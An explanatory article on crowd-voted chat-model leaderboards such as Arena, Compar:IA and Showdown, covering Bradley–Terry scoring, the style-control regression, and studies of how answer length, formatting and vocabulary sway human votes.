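# Stylistic traits rewarded by human-preference arena leaderboards for chat models

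## How a crowd-voted arena ranks chat models

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to written requests, or prompts. A crowd-voted arena ranks these models by public vote. Members of the public enter any prompt they like, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote on the answers. This avoids two problems with the older method, the benchmark, which compares models on a fixed set of questions with known answers. Much of what people ask a chat model has no answer key, and a fixed set of questions loses its value once the questions leak into the models' training data.

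The best known of these sites is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A vote on Arena records which of two answers a person preferred, whether for its content, its presentation, or both. Length, headings and bullet points, a warm or confident tone, and flattery might all win votes without making an answer more correct. How much they do so depends partly on how the site collects votes and turns them into a ranking.

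### One battle

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes how a single comparison, called a battle, works. A visitor types a prompt of their choosing, and two models, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", answer side by side. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. An undecided visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, according to *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a company profile for Contrary Research. A keyword filter also discards conversations that mention a model or its maker, because such mentions can reveal a model's identity to the voter.

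The platform chooses which two models a visitor compares, and some pairs are more likely than others. Under the leaderboard policy of LMArena (2025), a public model appears more often when its score is higher or more uncertain. At least one model in each pair must be publicly available, but the other may be an unreleased model that its developer is testing under an alias. The score calculation gives more weight to votes on less common pairs so that the uneven sampling does not distort the scores.

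The voter's task is deliberately simple. Chiang and colleagues thought it difficult to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric, so they asked voters to choose between two answers instead of grading each one. Voters do not have to check facts, run code, give a reason, or report whether the answer worked. Some may do so anyway, but a vote from someone who verified every claim counts the same as one from someone who skimmed the opening lines. A reader's immediate preference is perhaps most of what there is to measure in a joke or a rewording, but a voter judging a legal answer or a long proof may miss an error, and the model is then not penalized for it.

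### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would penalise a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength and predicts the odds of a win from the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. When the strengths are equal the exponent is zero and the chance is one half; as a rises above b, the chance approaches one. Only the difference matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

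Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the votes yield the strengths. Each battle becomes one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it did not. A logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. (Arena can add differences in style, such as answer length, to the same regression, which is the basis of style control.)

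The method can compare two chat models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 4 to 1. This works only to the extent that a single number can describe a chat model's strength against every opponent on every kind of prompt. One number is a poor description of a model that wins on code and loses on poetry. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold, and they compute their margins of error by a method that remains valid in large samples when it doesn't. In that case, the score is an average over the prompts the crowd happened to submit.

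The published Arena Score is the same strength on a stretched scale, which follows the Elo ratings of chess: a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. For a gap of D points,

P(higher-scoring model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When D is 100, the power of ten is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.640. The table applies the formula to several gaps, ignoring ties.

| Gap in Arena Score | Odds of a win | Chance of a win | Wins in 1,000 battles |
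|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 500 |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% | 529 |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% | 571 |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% | 640 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 909 |

A 20-point lead thus amounts to 29 more wins per thousand battles than an even split. Even at 100 points, the lower-scoring model still wins more than a third of the time. A tidier layout would need to turn only three losses into wins in every hundred battles to put a model about 20 points ahead of an otherwise identical rival.

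Chance can produce gaps of the same size. LMArena's policy is to list a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. If a model has 1,000 decisive votes, all against one equally strong opponent, luck could shift its share of wins by about three percentage points in either direction (a 95% interval), or a little over 20 points of Arena Score. Telling a five-point gap from no gap would take more than 18,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues therefore derive ranks from confidence intervals. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models can share first place, and a reader who looks only at the order of the scores will see clearer differences between models than the votes support.

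The scores are also purely relative, so first place does not mean that voters found the answers good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A ranking can therefore stay the same while voters become less satisfied with every model on it.

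### Who votes, and on what

The published data include many details about the prompts but few about the voters. The battle log that Chen and colleagues used holds about 1.8 million battles. Each record gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the lengths of the prompt and answers, and labels for the kind of task. The log does not record voters' age, occupation or expertise. Its only information about them is a scrambled identifier that the platform derives from a network address. People in an office may share one address, and one person may use several, so the number of distinct voters is approximate.

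By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 243,000 votes from some 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The average prompt was 95 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and the average answer was 269. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

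A later public release covers 53 models and about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists English, Polish, Russian and Chinese as its four most frequent prompt languages. The prominence of Polish reflects that voters are self-selected, not a sample of the world's population or of paying customers. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 126 language labels in the same release, and task labels that include mathematics, creative writing and instruction following. Zhang puts the share of new prompts at about 75% a day as of December 2024.

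Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the arena's users as a large community of model enthusiasts. The platform's developers had expected mainly hobbyists and researchers, according to a ZDNet Korea article that the outlet says it produced with the help of AI tools. The user base has grown enormously since. When it announced its funding in January 2026, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Not all of these conversations produce votes, since the site also offers ordinary chat with a single model. The growth may well have brought in a broader public, but the vote data released in 2024 and 2025 are too old to show it.

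The founders defend relying on ordinary users. ZDNet Korea quotes co-founder Ion Stoica as saying that nearly all the experts they approached declined for lack of time. Fellow co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos argues that a person can hold a valuable opinion without a doctorate. He is surely right about many everyday requests, but the argument is weaker when the quality of an answer depends on facts the voter does not know.

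Other arenas collect votes from different groups of people. Compar:IA, which the French Ministry of Culture launched in 2024, uses the same blind comparison but is aimed at French speakers. After the vote, it reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer consumed. Scale AI's Showdown, which opened in 2025, draws its votes from the company's own international network of contributors. Scale knows more about these contributors than Arena knows about its visitors, so it can publish separate rankings by voter traits such as age, education and language.

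### From university project to company

Arena began as a side project of the Large Model Systems Organization (LMSYS), a research group centred at the University of California, Berkeley. Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang were doctoral students there, and they worked with Stoica, a professor who had co-founded the software company Databricks. The founding paper dates the first data to April 2023, while *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study by researchers at Cohere Labs and several other institutions, gives May as the launch date. In its early years the project relied on volunteers, academic funds and sponsors, including venture capital firms.

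Chatbot Arena became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., in April 2025. A month later it raised $100 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the deal valued the company at $600 million. In January 2026 the company, then called LMArena, announced a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It has since shortened its name to Arena. Its latest round raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, according to the Romanian business site StartupCafe's *„Unicornul” Arena, co-fondat de românul Ion Stoica, atrage 200 milioane dolari finanțare* (2026). StartupCafe quotes the company's announcement for its revenue but not for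 the valuation, so the $3.1 billion figure rests on the site's own report.

The revenue comes from evaluation services, which the company began selling in September 2025. AI developers and other businesses pay it to measure how users respond to their models, and the January announcement lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the firms it works with. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported in June that annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Arena earns this money from the industry whose products it ranks. This gives both the company and its customers a stake in the public's trust in the scores, though it does not prove that the scores are biased.

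### What a high rank is worth

Developers care about the ranking because other people act on it. Willison wrote in April 2025 that investors were using Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, though this was his impression, not a calculation. Developers also advertise their ranks. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro at a Google event in May 2025, he announced that it ranked first across the LMArena leaderboard, according to ZDNet Korea. A first place means that voters preferred the model in blind battles, but it doesn't show by how much or why.

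The Gemini launch is a leading example in ZDNet Korea's summary of *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025), a media research study of LMArena. Hind calls the growing habit of presenting AI progress as a series of public contests "arena-ization." He traces it to a desire to capture attention within and beyond the AI community, which helps companies expand and sell their products. He calls developers' efforts to win that attention through the rankings "arena gaming." According to ZDNet Korea, he also warns that leaderboards make small changes in rank look like meaningful progress, and that developers then focus on edging past the leader instead of building something more useful.

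His method, a close description of one platform, is suited to studying how companies use ranks, but it cannot measure how many customers or investors a first place brings in. A launch claim also doesn't show that a company tuned its model to win votes, since Google could have built a better model and then advertised the result. Still, the incentive to tune for votes is clear. A developer that wins three more battles in every hundred may overtake a rival at the top of the table, and its score rises by the same amount whether those wins come from better reasoning or a more attractive layout.

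## Style control: separating presentation from model strength

By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI, ranked alongside much larger models on Arena's leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. Li and colleagues suspected that presentation partly explained these results. In August 2024 they published style control, a method for estimating how much presentation affected the rankings, in a post that first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).

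A terse model that writes good code and accurate answers can get the same Arena Score as a model that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted, flowery replies, if voters split evenly between them. Style control estimates how each model would have scored if the competing answers had been equally long and similarly formatted. It also estimates how much length and formatting added to the chance of a win.

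### Adding style to the regression

Style control keeps the logistic regression behind the ordinary ranking and adds four columns to each battle's row of data. They record how the two answers differed in:

- length, in tokens
- number of headers
- number of bold passages
- number of lists

Chat models produce the last three with markdown, a notation that turns plain symbols into formatting on the screen. For a battle between models A and B, the regression becomes

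log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even contest. The terms a and b are the two models' strengths, which LMSYS calls the model coefficients. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the style coefficient for that feature. When the answers match on all four features, the style terms are zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An adjusted score therefore predicts how a model would do in battles with matched presentation, whereas a raw score summarises the battles as they took place.

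The regression estimates model strengths and style coefficients together, and it can separate them because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose A usually writes more than B, but B's answer is longer on some prompts. If A wins just as often on those prompts, length cannot explain its lead, and the regression gives A a higher strength. If A wins mainly when its answer is longer, the length coefficient rises and A's estimated strength falls. If the two models' answers always differed in length by the same proportion, comparisons between them alone could not show the effect of length.

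All pairs of models share the same four style coefficients. This is a considerable simplification, since it assumes that extra length helps equally in a poem and in tax advice, regardless of the model or the reader. The coefficients are averages over Arena's particular mix of prompts and voters.

### Measuring a difference in style

A difference of 20 tokens is trivial between two long answers and large between two short ones. LMSYS therefore divides each difference by the sum:

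z = (A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B now stand for the two answers' lengths, or their counts of headers, bold passages or lists. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33, as does any other pair in which one answer is twice as long as the other. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1.

The formula suits formatting less well. If one answer has no headers, the ratio is at its extreme whether the other has one header or twelve. The regression also counts headers whether or not they help, so it treats a header that organises a long manual the same as one above a two-line reply.

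LMSYS presents the general technique as standard statistics and cites a recent forerunner, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a language model, instead of a person, judges whether a model's answer is better than a fixed baseline model's. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* estimates what the judge would have preferred if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. It fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero and uses the predicted preferences as the corrected score.

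Style control applies the same "what if" question to human votes, and covers formatting as well as length. The two methods measure length differently. Length-controlled AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies a hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out for very large gaps. On that scale, 520 against 500 tokens counts as much as 40 against 20. Correcting for length is also simpler to justify in AlpacaEval, because a judge model's preference for longer answers is only a measurement flaw, whereas a person who votes for a longer answer may have found it more useful. Critics and defenders of style control disagree about how much of this usefulness the adjustment removes.

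### The coefficients of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression three times: with all four features, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

When the regression includes all four features, the length coefficient is eight times the largest formatting coefficient. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. The post gives no margins of error for these numbers, so the order of the three formatting features deserves little weight.

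Removing length from the regression more than triples the coefficient for lists, nearly triples the one for bold text, and almost doubles the one for headers. This is probably because long answers usually contain more formatting, so the formatting coefficients absorb some of the advantage of length. Removing the formatting features instead raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267. A study that counted bullet points but ignored length would therefore greatly overstate how persuasive bullet points are.

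The length coefficient could be inflated by something that none of the four style features measures. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model explains its steps. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, in which case the regression would attribute the improvement to length instead of reasoning. The data are observational, since nobody randomly assigned voters long and short versions of the same answer. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

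### A worked example

The meaning of a coefficient of 0.249 depends on the unit. LMSYS writes "normalize" before the ratio (A − B)/(A + B) without defining the word. It usually means standardisation, which rescales a feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation. That reading fits the post's remark that style coefficients need normalising before comparison, and the figures below assume it.

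Take two models of equal strength, and let A's answer be one standard deviation longer than B's with the same formatting. The strengths cancel, and the log-odds are 0.249. The chance that A wins is then

1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) = 0.562

or about 56%. To convert log-odds to Arena points, multiply by 400 and divide by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 2.303. The result is 43 points. By the same conversion, one standard deviation more lists is worth about 5 points, more headers about 4, and more bold text about 3.

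Now suppose that A is the stronger model by 50 adjusted points, or 0.288 in log-odds. The outcome depends on how long its answer is:

| A's answer compared with B's | Log-odds | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | 0.288 − 0.249 = 0.039 | 51% |
| Equally long | 0.288 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.288 + 0.249 = 0.537 | 63% |

If model A's answers were typically one standard deviation shorter than model B's, the two would be almost level in a raw ranking, but A would lead by about 50 points in the adjusted ranking.

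The assumption about units matters because, if "normalize" referred only to the ratio itself, an answer twice as long would score 0.33 on the length feature and gain only about 14 points. Even under standardisation, the coefficient does not show how many extra words would add 43 points, because the post does not report the standard deviation.

### How the ranks moved

LMSYS applied the adjustment to the whole leaderboard and to its "hard prompts" category, which covers more demanding requests. The table gives the results for eight models, some of them tied.

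| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Formatting only | All four features | Hard prompts, raw to adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 to 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 to 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 to 11 |
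| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 to 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 to 7 |

Five of these models shared sixth place in the raw ranking, but after the adjustment they ranked 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th. GPT-4o mini fell five places and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These shifts partly explain the two results that prompted the exercise. But ChatGPT-4o stayed first in all three versions of the overall ranking, and two experimental versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second.

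The post's summary lists Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, among those that "rise substantially", but in the post's figures the model stays sixth overall and gains only one place on hard prompts.

A style feature with a small coefficient can still affect a model's rank, because the change in the model's score depends on the coefficient multiplied by the model's usual difference from its opponents on that feature. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone, although length has by far the larger coefficient. Claude 3 Opus was probably closer to its rivals in length than in formatting. The eight-place rise overstates the role of formatting, since the formatting-only coefficients include some of the effect of length. With all four features in the regression, the rise is six places.

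Changes in rank are a poor measure of the size of these effects. A shift of a few points can move a model past several others when many models have similar scores, while a larger shift may leave its rank unchanged when scores are further apart.

### From option to default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. In early 2025, a copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face still listed the raw rank first and the style-adjusted rank beside it. A preview version of xAI's Grok-3 ranked first before the adjustment and third after it. When LMArena relaunched its site that May, it described style control as one of the site's features and did not call it the default.

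The adjusted ranking had probably become the default by late August 2025. On 26 August, Arena reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) that style had different effects in its search arena, where models answer with the help of web results, than in ordinary chat. It would therefore be "defaulting this leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry" while it studied the difference. This exception suggests that other rankings already used style control by default. The entry also shows that style coefficients estimated on one kind of task may not suit another.

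The changelog has no entry for the switch. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has logged all method changes there since July 2025, and the first entry is dated 14 July. The switch therefore probably happened between early 2025 and mid-July of that year. Anyone who compares a model's advertised rank from before that period with a later one may be comparing a raw ranking with an adjusted one.

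This account fits the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, where Arena (2026) listed Claude 3 Opus 268th, GPT-4o mini 277th and Grok-2 mini 287th. The adjusted ranking of August 2024 had the same order, but the raw ranking put Claude 3 Opus ten places below the other two. New opponents and new vote filters could also have changed the order, so the match is only supporting evidence. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data. The person who replied updated the file and did not say that the site showed a different ranking, which is even weaker evidence.

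Arena still calculates rankings both with and without style control. According to Arena, its public archive of past leaderboards has both versions for text, vision, search and document tasks. The rankings for web development, images and video come in only one version.

### What the ranking controls for now

Arena still appears to use the four features from 2024, as its changelog lists no change to them between July 2025 and October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that adds emoji counts and emotional tone. Arena said it would "soon" add this version to every category, but the changelog has no entry making it part of the default.

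In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added two more terms to the regression for its text, vision, search and document rankings, one for each bias, so that their fitted coefficients absorb the biases.

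Correcting for position uses the same mathematics as correcting for style, but it is easier to justify. An answer does not become better by appearing on the left, so removing that advantage loses nothing useful. Length and formatting, however, are part of the answer, so correcting for them may remove something readers had good reason to value.

LMArena publishes the code behind its leaderboards in an open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, which includes an example of the style-controlled version. However, it releases only a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can repeat the method on the public data but cannot fully reproduce the published scores.

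It is not established how much style control changes the scores of the leading models of late 2026. The November leaderboard shows one score for each model, and a comparison would need both the adjusted and unadjusted scores from the archive. The scores are close enough that a small adjustment could change the order. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 15th with 1,493, 34 points behind the leader. If the 2024 length coefficient still held and its units were standard deviations, a difference in length of one standard deviation would be worth more than those 34 points, and a sixth of a standard deviation would match the seven-point lead.

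The coefficient may have changed, since Arena now has different models and many more voters. If the leading developers' models now give answers of similar length and layout, the raw and adjusted rankings will nearly agree at the top, even if voters strongly prefer longer answers.

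## Answer length and formatting

In LMSYS's August 2024 regression, length mattered far more than formatting. Studies of other arenas also find that longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often, but their results differ on which feature matters most. Part of this difference comes from how the studies measure and combine the features, so it doesn't necessarily reflect differences between voters.

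*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena votes. The winners averaged 192 words and the losers 160, and the winners used bold text and lists more often. This does not show that voters like length, because a strong model may happen to write long answers and might have won with shorter ones too.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the markdown elements in chat models' replies and found that many of Claude's replies had no bold text or headers, while ChatGPT's formatting was more elaborate. If a study doesn't account for which model wrote each answer, a preference for ChatGPT could therefore look like a preference for bold text.

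### The Compar:IA study

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines these features in more detail, using 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, from the July 2026 release by Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The study is a preprint, and Zilinskas works at Compar:IA.

Compar:IA lets people go on chatting after they vote, and in 11.2% of these battles they did. Measuring the finished conversation would credit an answer with text that the voter had not yet seen. The study therefore cuts each record off at the moment of the vote, and it also removes any hidden reasoning stored alongside the visible answer. It then measures thirteen features of what remains:

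- five kinds of formatting: bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji
- length in tokens
- seven properties of the language, such as readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence length

Zilinskas and colleagues fitted the regression used for style control to 116 models. They report each coefficient as the change in the odds of winning when one answer exceeds the other by one standard deviation on that feature. For example, a 19.0% increase turns even odds into 1.19 to 1, or a 54.3% chance of winning. That would be about 30 points on Arena's scale.

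The table gives the main estimates. The first results column comes from fitting each formatting feature alone, the second from fitting all five together, and the third from the full model with all thirteen features.

| Feature | Alone | All five formatting features | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
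| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The full model uses 127,092 battles because some answers lacked a language measurement, and it caps extreme differences between answers. Neither change explains the fall in the bold estimate, which is +20.4% with the second column's features on the full model's battles.

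### Why the estimates shrink together

The estimate for each formatting feature falls when the regression includes the other four features, and the estimates for headers and lists fall by about 60%. Like LMSYS's regressions, this one divides the credit for a win among features that tend to occur together.

A regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting only by relying on answers that have one without the other, such as long answers with little bold text. The fewer such answers there are, the more the estimates depend on chance and on which other features the analyst has included.

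Combining the "alone" estimates would therefore count the same advantage several times. If two models are equally strong but one's answer is a standard deviation ahead on all five formatting features, the "alone" estimates multiply to odds of about 2.07 to 1 in its favor, a 67% chance of winning. The joint estimates give odds of 1.44 to 1, or 59%.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the features in any of the ten possible pairs reinforce each other, for example whether bold text helps more in an answer that already has headers. No pair showed an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, although the test had little power for the rarer features, such as code blocks.

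### Length and vocabulary

The 95% interval for the length coefficient in the full model is +5.7% to +10.6%. The estimate probably understates how well long answers do, because the same regression includes the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer, since common words recur. Its coefficient is −26.3%, so answers with a lower ratio win more often, and some of that association is due to length. The length coefficient was considerably larger in the regression without the language measures.

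The study also measures variety with the moving-average type-token ratio, which averages the ratio within a sliding window of 50 tokens, so total length hardly affects it. This measure has the largest positive association in the full model, at +16.8%, and the association remains positive when the calculation leaves out common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words (+13.3%).

Voters are probably not rewarding elegant vocabulary itself. An answer that names six medicines has more varied wording than one that repeats "the medicine", but it is also more specific. Zilinskas and colleagues make a similar point and avoid calling the measure of varied wording "richness". Readability formulas add little once the regression includes the other features.

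Differences between models account for much of the raw pattern. If the regression leaves out the models' identities, the estimate for bold rises from +11.0% to +29.1% and the estimate for vocabulary variety from +16.8% to +32.3%. Including the identities cuts the estimate for average sentence length from +23.7% to +2.3%, so voters apparently had other reasons for preferring models that write longer sentences.

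Individual votes are still hard to predict. Using the models' identities and the five formatting features, the regression correctly predicts the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to. Adding length and all seven language measures raises that to 64.2%.

### Differences between tasks

The averages hide large differences between kinds of request. The next table gives separately fitted formatting estimates for nine tasks. An asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval excludes zero.

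| Task | Battles | Bold | Headers | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Summarising | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +13.3%* | +3.2% | +6.4% |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +1.5% | +4.7% | +10.3% |
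| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.9%* | −3.3% | +16.8%* |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |

Bold text has its strongest association in advice and its only negative one in translation. It may help readers skimming advice find the main recommendation, but a translation rarely needs emphasis that the original lacked. The translation interval includes zero, however, so it's unclear whether bold text does harm there. Code blocks appear almost irrelevant in the overall estimate because a gain in coding requests offsets a loss in ordinary writing. Their strong positive association in translation is harder to explain, though they do make a passage easy to copy.

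These figures are rougher than the main ones. The study sorts requests by keywords in the opening prompt, and nobody has checked the sorting on these data. About a third of prompts fall into "other". There are 45 estimates, including those for emoji, and the intervals are not adjusted for this number, so one or two of the results marked with asterisks may be due to chance.

The estimate for bold text is more consistent when results are sorted by subject. It is positive in all 14 subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, although the intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero.

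### Short answers and long conversations

Extra length is associated with winning mainly when answers are short. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length raises the odds of winning by 44.6%, enough to move an even chance of winning to 59%. Among answers above the median, it raises the odds by only 6.3%, which would move an even chance to 51.5%. The median answer has 691 tokens, so the effect of length weakens at a few hundred words. The effect of vocabulary variety is larger among long answers, where it raises the odds by 16.5%, compared with 4.5% among short ones.

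A simple explanation is that short answers often leave out something the reader wanted, which longer answers usually include. The way the study measures length may also contribute. It counts the difference in tokens, and 300 more tokens double a 300-token answer but lengthen a 1,500-token answer by only a fifth. If voters notice proportional differences, the same number of extra tokens will matter less in longer answers, even if voters' preference for length stays the same.

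Bold text loses most of its association with winning when the conversation has more than one exchange before the vote, as it did in about 11% of the battles. In the full model, bold falls from +15.8% in single-exchange battles to +3.1% in longer ones, and headers fall from +8.6% to +3.5%. The drops for length (+10.9% to +7.7%) and vocabulary variety (+16.2% to +13.7%) are not statistically significant.

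Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text and headers help readers see at a glance where the important parts are. They cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such cues helped people learn from teaching materials. Layout is one of the few things a voter can judge in a first exchange, but it may matter less after several, when the voter has also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to correction. Applying the meta-analysis to longer conversations is conjecture, though, because it found no sign that cues matter less to learners who already know more about the subject.

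More mundane explanations are also possible. People choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have harder problems or more patience. The study also counts formatting across all the exchanges before the vote, so ten extra bold passages mean fewer per response in a long conversation. This counting method probably isn't the whole explanation, because length is added up the same way and its association falls much less.

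The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety hold up in several other checks. Voters chose the competing models in 19% of the battles, and another 8% used deliberately uneven pairings. Among random pairs alone, the full model's estimates are +12.4% for bold and +16.0% for vocabulary variety, both close to the main results, while the estimate for length drops from +8.3% to +5.0%. The data contain no user identifiers, so it is unclear how much a few frequent voters shape the results.

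### Length, formatting and waiting on Showdown

Scale AI's arena, Showdown, collects votes during ordinary use. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, their current model and a rival both answer the latest message, with both models' names hidden, and the conversation continues from the answer the user prefers. Most requests are conversational, and coding makes up 12.4%.

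An answer that is 2,000 tokens longer than its rival wins 67% of the time, and one that is 2,000 tokens shorter wins 20%. If an answer's position on the left or right doesn't affect votes, the remaining 13% are ties, and the longer answer wins about 77% of the votes that pick a winner. These percentages are not adjusted for which model wrote the answer. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any adjustment, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for Gemini.

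Scale AI therefore fits its own version of style control, which adjusts for three differences between the answers: length in tokens, number of markdown elements, and loading time. It reports that users favour answers that are longer, more formatted and slower to load, but it gives the resulting rank changes instead of coefficients. Adjusting for length alone moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for markdown alone moves OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Through OpenAI's API, o3 often returned answers without markdown, and Showdown displayed them unchanged.

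The preference for slower answers is surprising. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. Slower models may also have given better answers in ways that the other features miss, and the company acknowledges that such hidden factors are possible. Adjusting for loading time alone drops the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before replying from second to seventh, which penalises it for useful work if the extra time improved its answers.

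### Why the platforms' coefficients are not comparable

On Arena in 2024, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by about 28%, assuming the units described earlier, and the same amount of extra bold text raised them by about 2%. The full Compar:IA model gives 8.3% for length and 11.0% for bold text. The two pairs of numbers measure different things, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing them, so they don't show that French voters care more about bold text and less about length than Arena voters do.

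Compar:IA uses the plain difference between two answers instead of Arena's ratio. Twenty bold passages against none count twenty times as much as one against none, while Arena's scale treats both gaps as equal. If voters respond to heavy formatting but barely notice a single bold phrase, Arena's measure will miss much of the effect.

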